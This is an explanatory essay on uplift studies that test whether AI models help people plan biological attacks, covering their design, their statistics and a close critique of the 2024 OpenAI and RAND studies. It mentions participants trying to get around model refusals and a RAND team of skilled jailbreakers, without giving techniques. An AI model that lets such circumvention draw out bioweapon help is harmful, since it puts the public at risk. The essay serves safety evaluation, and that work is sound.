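# Can small uplift studies of experts and students support conclusions about future AI models and biological risk?

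## What is an uplift study, and what is it asked to show?

An uplift study is an experiment that measures how much access to an AI model improves what people can do. Researchers give some participants the model and the rest only the internet, set everyone the same tasks and compare the results. The uplift is the improvement that comes from the model. These models are large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Researchers have run uplift studies in software development, legal work and customer service. In biology, the worry is that a model might help someone make a biological weapon, by improving their plan or by supplying laboratory skills they lack. Researchers can't test this directly, so participants instead answer written questions, draft hypothetical plans or carry out safer laboratory procedures. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier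 AI Governance*, interviewed 16 people with experience of running uplift studies. Six of the 16 studies they discussed concerned biology. The 16 studies had from under 20 to nearly 5,000 participants, with a median of 110.

Until about 2025, developers could use benchmarks, which are cheaper to run than uplift studies, as evidence against serious risk. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions that a model answers without a human user, and developers could cite the results as long as the model did worse than biologists. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, dates the end of that argument to early 2025, when OpenAI's model o3 outscored 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, saw a similar change within a single year, according to Último Segundo's *Anthropic bloqueia tentativas de criar armas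 biológicas com IA* (2026), a Brazilian press report. A high score does not prove danger either, since a person still has to get the knowledge out of the model, notice the wrong answers and act on the right ones. Because benchmarks no longer provided clear evidence against serious risk, developers had to rely more on studies with human participants.

### Uplift is a difference

A model that explains something dangerous adds nothing if the same person would have found the same explanation with a search engine. For this reason, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, want safety testers to ask whether a model increases the harm its users can do, as well as whether it ever produces dangerous content. Red-teaming, in which testers try to coax harmful output from a model, usually ends once the output appears. It can show that a model will produce dangerous information,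 but it cannot show uplift without a comparison group. The distinction matters a good deal in biology because dangerous material is already online. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), an early study with an internet-only control group, reported that online sources held more of it than the researchers had realised.

The word "uplift" suggests an improvement, but the measured difference can be zero or negative, so Paskov and colleagues call the term a misnomer. Organisations also define it differently. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) notes that OpenAI has used the word for the change in a model's performance from one version to the next, which involves no human participants. Readers who see "uplift" in a developer's document should therefore check what the developer compared.

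Researchers can express uplift as a difference or as a ratio, and the choice affects how alarming the result looks. Success rates that rise from 1% to 2% and from 20% to 40% have both doubled, but the first rise adds one success per hundred people and the second adds twenty. Vaccaro and colleagues prefer the ratio because it lets them compare tasks scored on different scales. If nobody in the control group succeeds, the ratio becomes infinite, and they treat that as a warning that the model has made a previously impossible task possible. This seems risky in small studies, because zero successes among 20 people is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 14%. An infinite ratio may therefore only reflect a small control group.

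### How a study runs

Researchers first decide whose abilities they want to measure. A novice has almost no laboratory experience, a student has some university biology, and an expert has a doctorate or the equivalent, plus laboratory practice. These boundaries take work to enforce. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) set both minimum and maximum education requirements in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, a study by Amazon and Nemesys Insights of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) planning. Biology participants needed at least one completed college course in a relevant subject but could not have a degree in the field. The team invited over 7,000 people, and 527 usable participants remained across the four domains, 139 of them in biology.

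Researchers then randomly assign participants to work with or without the model. If participants chose for themselves, the keenest and most skilled might pick the model, and the effect of their skill would be mistaken for the effect of the model. Random assignment removes this problem on average, but with groups of 20, most of the better biologists can still end up in the same group. Both groups usually have the internet, and the model group often gets a version of the model without the usual refusals, because researchers want to learn what the model could contribute.

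Drawing out a model's full capability (elicitation) takes practice, so researchers often teach participants how to use it. If they teach only the group that gets the model, they can't separate the effect of the model from the effect of the training. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, a trial in a physical laboratory, by training all participants before randomly assigning them to groups.

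Researchers judge success on the tasks by a chosen outcome, called the endpoint. Careful teams register it publicly before they see any data, since otherwise they could try several outcomes and report the one that looks best. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend a third condition in which the model does the task alone. Without it, researchers cannot tell whether participants used the model well or simply copied its answer.

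Experts then grade the work without knowing which group it came from. In the study by Gupta and colleagues, at least four specialists graded each plan, and an extra grader joined when scores differed by three or more points on an 11-point scale. Participants still know whether they have a chatbot. Those without one may lose motivation, which inflates the measured uplift, or try harder, which reduces it. Writing style can also affect the grades. OpenAI observed that answers from its model group tended to be longer and more detailed, but could not tell whether these participants had found more information or had only written more down.

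Finally, the researchers compare the groups. The standard comparison is between different people, but Gupta and colleagues also had one group write a plan without the model on the first day and revise it with the model on the second. Comparing different people measured how much the model helped with writing a plan from scratch, while comparing the same people's plans across days measured how much it helped with improving an existing one. In at least one of the four domains, the two effects were both significant but in opposite directions.

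### Reading the numbers

Suppose 40 people attempt a task, 20 with an AI model and 20 without one, as a control group. Six people (30%) succeed in the control group, compared with eleven (55%) in the model group.

The effect size is the gap between the two groups' results. Here it is 25 percentage points. Dividing the success rate in the model group by the rate in the control group gives a risk ratio of about 1.8. When graders award marks, researchers often divide the difference in average marks by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual marks vary, and call the result *d*.

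The p-value is the probability of seeing a gap at least this large if the model made no difference. For these 40 people it is about 0.20 (by Fisher's exact test, counting gaps in either direction). Researchers conventionally call a result statistically significant when the p-value is below 0.05, so this result is not significant. Because the calculation assumes that the model made no difference, a p-value of 0.20 does not mean there is a 20% chance that this assumption is true.

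The 95% confidence interval is more informative. It gives the range of true effects that fit the data reasonably well, and intervals calculated this way contain the true effect in about 95% of repeated studies. In the example, the interval runs from roughly −5 to +50 percentage points, so the model might slightly hinder people or more than double their success rate.

A credible interval looks similar but comes from Bayesian statistics, in which researchers state beforehand how plausible they find different effects and then update that view with the data. Given those starting assumptions, the true effect has a 95% probability of lying inside a 95% credible interval. If the researchers start by treating every success rate as equally likely, the interval again runs from about −5 to +50 points, and the probability that the model helps at all is about 94%. The results from the same 40 people are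 therefore consistent with both "no significant difference" and "the model probably helps".

Statistical power explains how this can happen. Power is the probability that a study detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists. If the model raises success from 30% to 55%, a study with 20 people per group will reach significance only about a quarter to a third of the time, depending on the test. To reach the customary 80%, researchers would need roughly 60 to 70 people per group. Significant results from low-powered studies also tend to overstate the effect. If six people in the control group succeeded, fourteen in the model group would have to succeed for the difference to be significant, a gap of 40 percentage points when the true gap is 25.

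The invented study found no statistically significant difference, which is called a null result. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* warns against reading a null result as proof of no effect when the researchers have not shown how precise their estimate is. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, recommends that developers state what a small uplift study has the power to show. Researchers who want to claim that a model makes no important difference can run an equivalence test. They set the largest effect they would consider harmless, then check whether the data exclude anything bigger. The invented study would fail this test because its data cannot exclude even a 40-point gain. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend such tests because in this field overlooking a dangerous model does more harm than a false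 alarm.

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) concluded, after trial runs with volunteers, that hypothesis testing made little sense for uplift studies, which should instead describe in detail how a model changes the way people work. It also argued that nobody currently uses these studies for go/no-go decisions. The argument for description is reasonable, because a p-value can't explain why people failed, but the claim about decisions looks weak. Gupta and colleagues report that Amazon added safeguards before wide release where its model had met or approached preset criteria, and Último Segundo reports that Anthropic activated stricter protections for Claude Opus 4 after tests that included a comparison with an internet-only group.

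### From a result to a claim about risk

The invented study supports only the claim that, on this task, the 20 people with access to this model did 25 points better than the 20 without it, with a wide margin of uncertainty. Even that depends on a sound control group. If people in that group used a chatbot at home without saying so, or their search engine showed them AI-written answers, the study would understate the uplift. The section *What should access to a model be compared with?* addresses this problem. A claim about future biological risk requires four further inferences.

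One inference is from the study's participants to other people. In a small group, chance can distort the result, and *How large an effect could studies of this size detect?* examines by how much. Real attackers also do not sign up for experiments, so researchers recruit students or professionals, who have different motives and constraints. Recruiting more of them would not solve this problem. As Paskov and colleagues point out, policy decisions often depend on rare or adversarial behaviour, and the average result from a group of volunteers is a poor guide to that.

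Another step is to generalize from the task to a real attempt. Researchers have to narrow a scenario to one or a few routes before they can study it, and a null result on one route doesn't rule out uplift on the others. Many studies also assess only written work. Gupta and colleagues had specialists estimate how likely each plan was to work, but nobody carried out a plan, so those estimates remain judgments. *Do results on paper hold in the laboratory?* tests this step.

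People also use results from the tested model to draw conclusions about later ones. METR counted four new frontier models released while one laboratory trial was running. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reanalysed transcripts from that trial and found that the mid-2025 models had often given wrong advice, a problem that was less common in 2026 models. Users change as well. One practitioner interviewed by Paskov and colleagues complained that people confuse how well participants use a model today with how well they would use it after a few years of practice. The sections *How quickly does a result go out of date?* and *Can a result on one model predict the effect of a more capable one?* discuss whether this inference holds.

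*What does a measured uplift say about biological risk?* tests the last inference, from performance to risk. Developers have promised stronger safeguards once a model reaches certain capability thresholds, but a higher score on a task does not show how likely an attack is, because an attacker also needs materials, practical skill and persistence. OpenAI noted that bioterrorism has remained rare even though much of the relevant information is already online, which suggests that something other than a lack of information usually stops people. OpenAI could not say how large an increase in access to information would be dangerous.

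## What did the first studies of experts and students find?

In January 2024, about a week apart, two organisations published studies of whether language models help people plan biological attacks. RAND, an American non-profit research organisation, gave teams seven weeks to write a plan. OpenAI gave individuals a few hours of written tasks. RAND's study was the only earlier comparison between a model and the internet that OpenAI could cite. Neither organisation found a statistically significant difference between people who had a model and people who had only the internet. Newer models have long since replaced the ones they tested, so the findings are out of date, but the argument over how to interpret them applies to any study of this size.

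### OpenAI's 100 participants

OpenAI recruited 50 experts and 50 students who had taken at least one university course in biology. It randomly assigned 25 people from each cohort to work with only the internet. The other 25 also had GPT-4, OpenAI's most powerful model at the time. OpenAI kept the numbers low partly for safety, because everyone who takes part in such a study learns something about biological weapons. It acknowledged that a study of 100 people could detect only very large effects.

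The biosecurity consultancy Gryphon Scientific wrote five tasks, one for each stage of making a biological weapon, from the initial idea to release. Each task covered a different process and biological agent, so that nobody could combine the answers into a single plan. Every participant attempted all five, in random order, during a supervised session of up to five hours. The median participant needed about three hours, and only two ran out of time. Control participants would be disqualified if they used a chatbot or an AI search tool, and a supervisor watched the experts' screens to enforce the rule.

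OpenAI measured performance in five ways. Graders scored each answer from 1 to 10 for accuracy (whether it included the key steps), completeness (whether it included the details needed to carry them out) and innovation. OpenAI also recorded how long each task took and asked participants how difficult they found it.

Experts with GPT-4 scored an average of 0.88 points higher on accuracy across the five tasks than experts without it, and 0.82 points higher on completeness. Among students, the gains were 0.25 and 0.41 points. OpenAI found nothing notable on the other three measures. Innovation scores were low in every group, and participants with GPT-4 neither finished sooner nor found the tasks easier.

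OpenAI gave the two cohorts different versions of GPT-4, which may explain why it seemed to help experts more than students in these figures. The experts used a research version that answered dangerous questions directly. The students used the public version, and OpenAI noticed that they spent a fair amount of time trying to get around its refusals. A keyword search found refusals or technical errors in about 10% of the students' conversations and 1% of the experts'. The students' smaller gain could therefore be due to their lack of expertise, the restrictions on their model, a combination of the two, or chance.

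The students were also unusual, with a median age of 25 and more education and experience than OpenAI had expected. About half of them used language models every day, compared with very few of the experts. OpenAI declined to draw strong conclusions about students in general or to compare its students with its experts. The study therefore provides little evidence about novices, the group developers later worried about most.

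OpenAI also wanted to know whether the gains mattered in practice, so it counted how many people in each group scored at least 8 out of 10 for accuracy. Only an answer scoring 10 would have completed the task, but OpenAI thought scores close to 10 were also worrying. On almost every task, more people reached 8 with GPT-4 than without it, but none of these differences was statistically significant. The results for experts were similar with a cut-off of 7. Hardly anyone scored 9 or 10 except on the first task, so there was almost nothing to analyse at those cut-offs.

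Several features of the design may have made GPT-4 look less useful than it was. Participants could not use it with tools such as web browsing. They worked alone, although some past attackers have worked in groups. Those given GPT-4 were also free to ignore it, and a few did, so the study measured the effect of having access to GPT-4 rather than of using it. OpenAI defended this last choice by arguing that a real attacker might also underrate the model.

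### Was the gain in accuracy significant?

OpenAI ran a separate test for each metric, task and cohort. The tests were one-sided, meaning they checked for a difference in only one direction, which makes significance easier to reach. OpenAI then applied the Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual threshold of 0.05 by the number of tests. It did not state how many tests it counted, but if it included every combination of five metrics, five tasks and two cohorts, there were 50, and a p-value had to be below 0.001 to be significant. With 25 people per group, this correction would raise the difference between groups needed for significance from about 0.47 standard deviations to about 0.92.

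No difference was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. However, OpenAI noted in a footnote that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if it had assessed only that measure and made no correction.

Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, cited the footnote to argue that OpenAI had run the wrong test and so underreported a real danger. In his view, the Bonferroni correction guards against researchers making many comparisons without a clear hypothesis and reporting whichever one gives a significant result. OpenAI did have a clear hypothesis, that access to the model makes people more accurate. Marcus thought it should have tested this once, on accuracy across all the tasks.

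There is a good case for correcting the results of individual tasks for the number of tests. If GPT-4 made no difference to anything and the 50 tests were independent, there would still be a 92% chance that at least one came out significant at the 0.05 level. Without a correction, OpenAI might have announced that GPT-4 helps with one stage of making a weapon when it had only found noise. The tests were not independent, since the same people did every task, and this makes the Bonferroni correction stricter than necessary. A milder correction would therefore be reasonable, but some correction is still needed.

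Marcus is largely right about total accuracy, because a correction designed for 50 comparisons should not be applied to a single one. But his single test is only safe if the researchers choose it before they see the data, and OpenAI's publication does not identify total accuracy as the main endpoint. Anyone comparing overall scores could have tested five metrics in two cohorts, and correcting for those ten tests would lower the significance threshold to 0.005. OpenAI's footnote gives no p-value, so it does not show whether total accuracy would pass. Marcus wanted a larger follow-up with a single preregistered test, which would have resolved the problem.

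The footnote allows a rough estimate of the uncertainty. OpenAI did not specify which cohort it meant, but it more likely meant the experts, who gained 0.88 points. If OpenAI used a one-sided test here too, and the result only just passed, the 95% confidence interval for that gain runs from about −0.2 to +1.9 points. If the result passed comfortably, the interval is narrower and lies entirely above zero.

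Marcus made two further arguments based on the number of experts who scored at least 8. He disliked such cut-offs because they throw information away, but accepted this one for the sake of argument. He pointed out that on each of the five tasks, more experts reached 8 with GPT-4 than without it. He compared this to flipping five coins and getting five tails, which happens 1 time in 32.

Unlike coin tosses, these five results depend on one another, because they come from the same 50 people. If chance had put a few of the stronger biologists in the model group, they would probably have raised its results on every task. The size of this effect depends on how strongly a person's scores on different tasks are correlated. With a correlation of 0.3, all five results would favour the model by luck roughly 1 time in 10, and with a correlation of 0.5, about 1 time in 6. A colleague whom Marcus quotes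 noted that nine of the ten comparisons across both cohorts pointed the same way. The students were different people, so their results add some independent evidence, but their average gain was small.

Marcus's other argument concerned a single task, on which 1 of the 25 experts in the control group scored at least 8, compared with 4 of the 25 in the model group. He suggested that experts were therefore four times more likely to succeed with the model, and found it shocking that neither OpenAI nor the press had mentioned this. The risk ratio is 4, but its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.5 to 33, so the data are compatible with the model halving an expert's chances or multiplying them many times over. If GPT-4 had made no difference, the model group would still have got at least four of the five high scores about 17% of the time (by a one-sided Fisher's exact test). One more high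 score in the control group would have cut the ratio to 2.

Marcus also chose this task after seeing the results for all the tasks. Corrections for multiple comparisons are meant to guard against this kind of selection, so it is odd to use the figure in an argument against correcting. "Succeed" here only means writing an answer that a grader scored 8 or higher.

Even so, the study does not support the view that GPT-4 made no difference. Marcus was right that a null result cannot prove this, least of all with 25 people per group. The study is best read as moderate evidence that GPT-4 without refusals helped experts write more accurate answers, though it could not measure precisely how much. OpenAI similarly wrote that access to the research version may increase experts' ability to find information about biological threats.

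OpenAI's choice of statistics fits poorly with the study's purpose. OpenAI wanted the study to work as a tripwire, an early signal that a model needed more caution and further testing. It also wrote that missing a real effect may be far worse here than raising a false alarm. But the Bonferroni correction makes false alarms less likely and real effects easier to miss. OpenAI recognised this conflict and called for better methods, but it still led with the corrected result.

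### RAND's teams

RAND tested whole plans rather than the separate pieces of knowledge that OpenAI had tested. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) describes an exercise in which teams of three researchers played attackers. RAND wrote four scenarios with different attackers, aims and resources. For each scenario, one team had only the internet, a second also had a chatbot that RAND called LLM A, and a third had another chatbot, LLM B. RAND did not name the models, which both dated from the summer of 2023. The teams had seven weeks, and each member could work up to 80 hours. RAND suggested that each team include a strategist, someone with experience in biology and someone who knew language models.

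Four specialists in biology and four in security then scored the plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). They first scored separately, then met to discuss their disagreements and gave final scores. RAND combined the biological and operational scores into one viability score by multiplying them and taking the square root. A plan that was strong in one respect and hopeless in the other therefore scored worse than one that was mediocre in both.

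| Viability score (1–9) | Internet only | Internet and LLM A | Internet and LLM B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario 1 | 3.21 | 2.87 | 1.98 |
| Scenario 2 | 4.32 | 5.11 | 3.24 |
| Scenario 3 | 3.57 | 2.37 | 3.24 |
| Scenario 4 | 2.99 | 4.22 | 3.37 |
| Average | 3.52 | 3.64 | 2.96 |

Teams with a model scored 0.22 points lower on average than teams without one (p = 0.64). LLM A teams scored 0.12 points higher than the internet-only teams (p = 0.87), and LLM B teams scored 0.56 points lower (p = 0.25). No plan came close to being satisfactory.

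These averages come from very few plans. Mouton and colleagues' published figures imply a 95% confidence interval for the overall difference of about −1.25 to +0.8 points, so the models might have made the plans considerably worse or usefully better. A single team could also shift the result. In scenario 4, the internet-only team spent the first page of its plan disputing the scenario's premise, and it received the lowest score of the four internet-only teams. Without that scenario, the models' apparent disadvantage would grow from 0.22 to nearly 0.6 points.

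Accounts of the RAND study differ on how many people took part. The report's acknowledgments list 45 participants, 27 from RAND and 18 from Gryphon Scientific, which matches 15 teams of three. Only 12 of those teams, or 36 people, were in the main comparison. RAND added the other three teams to explore the effect of experience. Since each team wrote one plan, the main result compares eight plans with four. Comparing RAND's 45 participants with OpenAI's 100 therefore overstates how much data RAND had.

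The models' refusals limit what the result can show. LLM A declined to answer many detailed questions, and most teams using it reported going back to ordinary internet searches. One team said it was hard to use even as a research assistant. LLM B gave more information, but its users had to check its answers and draw the information out in small pieces. The team that used LLM B in scenario 1 said it had got the information it needed, but it produced the worst plan of the 12. People's own reports of whether a model helped them may therefore be a poor measure of uplift.

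Mouton and colleagues concluded that planning a biological attack was beyond the capability of the models available in summer 2023. They based this on the p-value and on the chat logs, in which they found nothing that gave teams a meaningful advantage over the internet. This supports a claim about what people could get from two chatbots with their safeguards on, but it is much weaker evidence of what the models could have contributed without refusals, which RAND did not test.

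Two of RAND's three extra teams had operational experience but knew little about biology or language models, and their plans ranked last and third from last of all 15. RAND added the third team after noticing that other teams were struggling to get help from the models. Its members were skilled at jailbreaking, or getting around a model's refusals, but had no biological or operational background. Their plan scored 5.24, the highest of all.

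The model probably did not explain this team's result. Based on the logs, RAND attributed the team's strong biology score to careful reading of published research, and found that the team had not relied on the model for the central tactics of its plan. Three teams had worked on the same scenario with LLM B, and their scores were 1.25, 3.24 and 5.24. That spread of about four points is far larger than the 0.22-point difference between teams with and without a model. Mouton and colleagues concluded that who was on a team seemed to matter more than whether it had a model.

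That conclusion is plausible but is based on only a few teams, and the late team's top score is less reliable than the other scores. The team started and finished after the others, and only four specialists scored its plan instead of eight. Its plan also didn't go through the discussion that led to the final scores, which had lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average. A similar reduction would have put the late team's plan below the best plan from the main comparison.

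If team composition matters this much, the null result is weaker evidence that the model had no effect. Large differences between teams make any such effect harder to detect, and four internet-only teams are too few for those differences to average out. Mouton and colleagues acknowledged that the small sample might explain the lack of significance, and estimated that they could have detected a change of about 1.0 point.

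RAND's and OpenAI's results conflict less than they first appear to. RAND's confidence interval includes a modest benefit, although the two studies' scales measure different things. RAND's teams used models that refused many requests, as did OpenAI's students, who gained little. OpenAI found its larger gain among experts whose model did not refuse. OpenAI pointed to this difference in refusals, along with its larger sample, shorter tasks and use of individuals instead of teams.

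### How the results reached the public

Mouton and colleagues did not find a difference between eight plans and four, and they cautioned at the end of their report that "our results do not and could not disprove the existence of risk". RAND's publicity made broader claims about the danger of AI. Its newsletter *Does AI Increase the Operational Risk of Biological Attacks?* (2024) told subscribers that existing models were not capable of helping to plan such an attack, and that this suggested they did not increase the operational risk. According to the news site DailyAI, RAND also published the result under the title "Current Artificial Intelligence Does Not Meaningfully Increase Risk of a Biological Weapons Attack".

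OpenAI's result changed in a similar way as others reported it. Its summary reported "at most a mild uplift" in accuracy. Semafor wrote that GPT-4 posed "at most" a slight risk, and Bloomberg's headline was *OpenAI says GPT-4 poses little risk of helping create bioweapons*. Quartz went further and reported that GPT-4 did not pose a risk, though it warned readers that this did not mean they were safe. *GPT-4 Biothreat Risk is Low*, by the education company DeepLearning.AI, described the additional risk as negligible and welcomed the study as an antidote to alarmism. It correctly reported the gains of 0.88 and 0.82 points among experts but set them aside because they were not statistically significant.

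Some of this came from OpenAI's own wording. "At most" refers to the largest effect that the data allow, and OpenAI's data did not justify a low upper limit. If the gain in accuracy only just reached significance before correction, the data are consistent with a true gain of nearly two points out of ten. A small average improvement with a wide range of uncertainty would have been a more defensible summary. Journalists then replaced "uplift in accuracy" with "risk", which neither study had measured.

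In the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Matthew Walsh (2024) made a similar objection to both announcements. RAND had studied plan writing and OpenAI had studied access to information, so he thought both might have overstated their results by speaking of attacks and threat creation. He wanted readers to treat the two studies as guidance for designing better research, not as definitive findings.

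Walsh was also concerned about what a score hides. All of RAND's plans fell short, but they may have failed for different reasons, and comparing those reasons could help people design safeguards. OpenAI's scoring hid even more, because a participant who missed an early step got no credit for correct later steps in the same part of the task. This makes sense for judging whether a procedure would work, since an early failure ruins the rest. But it also means that a model could supply a good deal of correct information without raising the score.

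OpenAI gave each of its five tasks a different process and agent. Walsh mistakenly wrote that it had used a single threat scenario, and he doubted that this scenario could represent all the others. His worry about generalising is still partly justified, because each stage of the process appeared in only one task, and a different task for the same stage might have given a different result.

Walsh thought the source of funding for such studies was another difficulty. A company that tests its own model has an apparent conflict of interest, particularly when the result might influence regulation. Independent researchers avoid this conflict but may not get access to unreleased or modified versions. OpenAI could test a version of GPT-4 that did not refuse requests, but it had a commercial interest in the result. RAND, which had no model to sell, had to use chatbots that often refused to help.

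Both organisations later gave more worrying assessments. OpenAI used a similar design with experts and novices for GPT-4o, a later model, and rated its biological risk as low. By June 2025, however, its executives expected some successors to its o3 model to reach the company's high-risk category (Fortune, 2025). RAND published *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025), a title that nearly reverses the message of the 2024 newsletter. Brent and McKelvey wrote about newer models and did not rerun the earlier experiment. They argued that safety assessments had placed too much weight on tacit knowledge, the practical skill people learn by doing.

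## How large an effect could studies of this size detect?

With 25 people per group, a study has an 80% chance of detecting a model's effect only if the model raises scores by at least about 0.7 standard deviations. An effect that large would lift a typical participant above about three quarters of the people who worked without the model. OpenAI's study could reliably detect effects of roughly this size or larger, before any correction for multiple tests. It would often have missed smaller effects, which could still matter for safety.

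### From group size to detectable effect

Before recruiting anyone, researchers can calculate what size of effect a study could detect. Suppose graders score everyone's work, and let d be the model's true effect, measured in standard deviations of those scores. With n people in each of two groups, the difference between the groups' average scores varies by chance from one study to the next. The standard deviation of that difference, called the standard error, is √(2/n) in the same units as d, or 0.28 for 25 people per group.

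A result is significant if the observed gap exceeds z_α standard errors, where z_α depends on the threshold. For a one-sided test at the 5% level z_α is 1.645, so the observed gap has to be at least 0.47 standard deviations. If the true effect were exactly that large, chance would push the observed gap below the bar half the time, and the study would have a power of only 50%. To reach 80%, the true effect has to lie another 0.842 standard errors above the bar. This second number is z_β. The minimum detectable effect is the sum of the two parts, (z_α + z_β) × √(2/n), and solving for n gives the usual sample-size formula:

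n per group = 2(z_α + z_β)² / d²

For 25 people per group, the minimum detectable effect is (1.645 + 0.842) × 0.28, or 0.70. The table shows the same calculation for other group sizes and thresholds.

| People per group | One-sided test at 5% | Two-sided test at 5% | One-sided test at 5%, corrected for 50 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| 25 | 0.70 | 0.79 | 1.1 |
| 50 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.79 |
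| 100 | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.56 |
| 400 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.28 |

The last column illustrates correcting for 50 tests, as OpenAI may have done. The formula is a normal approximation, as *Statistical primer* notes, so it slightly understates the smallest effect that a study with small groups could detect. An exact calculation raises the corrected figure for 25 people from 1.1 to nearly 1.2.

Because the formula squares d, detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many people. An effect of 0.2 standard deviations, conventionally called small, needs about 390 people per group in a two-sided test. *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* (Naqvi, Divvi and colleagues, 2026) gives the same figure, and cites a review of that field in which fewer than 1% of studies had the power to detect an effect that small. With 25 people per group, a study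 has about a 17% chance of detecting an effect of 0.2 in a one-sided test, and less than a 1% chance after correction for 50 tests.

These standard deviations can be converted roughly into points on OpenAI's ten-point scale. If the footnote on total accuracy referred to the experts and to a one-sided test, the experts' average scores had a standard deviation of at most about 1.9 points. The study could then reliably detect a true gain of about 1.3 points in average accuracy, somewhat more than the 0.88 points it observed. Scores on a single task vary more than an average over five. If a person's scores on different tasks had a correlation of 0.3, the standard deviation for one task could be as high as 2.8 points. In that case, a true gain would have had to be about three points to have an 80% chance of reaching significance after correction for 50 tests.

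With that correlation, a comparison of averages over five tasks has the same statistical power as a comparison on one task with only 44% as many people. Researchers who worry about teaching too many people about biological weapons can therefore give each participant more tasks instead of recruiting more participants, provided they choose the average as their endpoint in advance.

All these calculations depend on the effect size researchers plan for. In health professions education, according to Naqvi and colleagues, teaching something typically beats teaching nothing by 0.7 to 1.0 standard deviations, but two active teaching methods usually differ by only 0.1 to 0.3. An uplift study also compares two active methods, because the control group can use the internet. The analogy is loose, and a model might help far more than a new style of lecture. Gupta and colleagues list one study of 57 novices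 in which models roughly quadrupled accuracy on computer-based biology tasks. Still, the education results are a reason not to assume a large effect merely because a small study can detect only large effects.

OpenAI intended to use the data from its first study to choose the sample size for later ones. It can reasonably use those data to estimate how much scores vary, but relying on them for the size of the effect is risky. Gelman and Carlin warn in *Beyond Power Calculations* (2014) that early estimates from small samples tend to be too large when they look interesting, so follow-up studies based on them end up too small as well. They also object to planning around the smallest effect that would matter, since the true effect may be smaller. That objection has less force in safety testing, because missing an effect too small to matter does little harm, but nobody has established where that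 threshold lies.

### When almost nobody succeeds

Some studies count complete successes instead of awarding marks. This measure is closer to what people worry about, but it gives very little information when success is rare.

Suppose all 25 people with a model fail. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies from the bench* (Carter and Woolson, 2004) derives how common an event could still be when a small medical safety trial observes none, where the event is a harmful side effect. If each person has a true probability p of succeeding, the probability that all n fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest plausible p is the one that makes this probability 5%, which is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). This is 11% for 25 people and 31% for eight, so after a study of eight people in which nobody succeeded, nearly a third of users might still be able to do the task. Researchers would need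 about 300 people, all failing, to rule out a success rate of 1%.

A common shortcut, the "rule of three", puts the upper limit at 3/n. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* restricts it to samples of more than 30, and for eight people it gives 38% instead of the exact 31%. Gupta and colleagues list two Anthropic studies with groups of about this size, a laboratory study with eight participants and a trial with 8 to 10 people per condition.

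Comparing two rare rates is harder still. The number of people needed per group is (z_α + z_β)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)², where p₁ and p₂ are the success rates without and with the model. In a two-sided test, researchers need about 80 people per group to detect a rise from 20% to 40%, but about 2,300 per group to detect a rise from 1% to 2%, because so few people succeed in either group.

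A small study could also miss the effect of a model that made an impossible task possible. If nobody can do a task without the model and 10% of people can do it with the model, a study with 25 people per group would detect the difference only about one time in ten, because at least five people in the model group have to succeed for a one-sided Fisher's exact test to be significant. Even if a quarter of people could do the task with the model, the study would miss the effect about 21% of the time.

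Graded scores avoid part of this problem because even participants who fail contribute information. But if a model turns two people in 25 from incapable to dangerous and does nothing for the others, the average score barely changes. Researchers who use graded scores assume that a model that helps the most able users will also help those of moderate ability. This may often be true, but the average score can't confirm it.

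### Why significant results exaggerate

When a small study does find a significant effect, it is likely to overstate the effect's size. With 25 people per group, an observed effect has to exceed about 0.55 standard deviations to be significant in a two-sided test. If the true effect is 0.2, every significant result in the right direction is at least 2.8 times the true effect. On average, significant results would be about 0.7, or 3.4 times the true effect.

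Gelman and Carlin call this average factor the exaggeration ratio, or type M (magnitude) error. It grows as power falls. At 80% power it is only 1.12, which researchers can largely ignore. Gelman and Carlin say it becomes a problem at about 50% power, where it is roughly 1.4. When the true effect is one standard error from zero, power is 17% and the ratio is about 2.5. Below about 10% power, significant results also have the wrong sign fairly often, which Gelman and Carlin call a type S (sign) error.

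Gelman and Carlin's main example shows that even thousands of participants may be too few. A study of 2,972 Americans reported that the most attractive parents had daughters 56% of the time, compared with 48% for everyone else (p = 0.015). Earlier research on the sex ratio suggested that the true difference was well under one percentage point. If it was one point, a significant result from a study of that size would overstate the difference about eightfold and have a 19% chance of being in the wrong direction. Gelman and Carlin could not detect this problem from the p-value and found it only by using an estimate of the effect from outside the study.

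Statisticians disagree about whether type S and M calculations are useful. Lakens (2025), in *Type S and M errors as a "rhetorical tool"*, argues that type S errors are conceptually incoherent and that there are better ways to teach people about inflated effects, such as showing them the smallest observed effect that could be significant. Gelman replied that he still recommends the calculations for planning and interpreting studies, although he rarely needs them himself because he doesn't select results by significance. Neither disputes that significant effects from small studies tend to be inflated. Lakens's simpler suggestion would help readers of uplift studies a lot, because anyone who knows that a study with 25 people per group can't produce a significant effect below 0.55 will be suspicious of a significant effect of 0.6.

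Gelman's reply also shows that the exaggeration comes from paying attention only to results that pass a threshold. A developer that publishes every estimate doesn't exaggerate in this way, although each estimate may still be far off by chance. But if newspapers report only the striking results, or a company acts only when measured uplift exceeds a threshold, the results that get attention will be too large on average. A stricter threshold, such as one set by a Bonferroni correction, makes this worse because only larger overestimates can pass.

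### Other ways to analyse a small study

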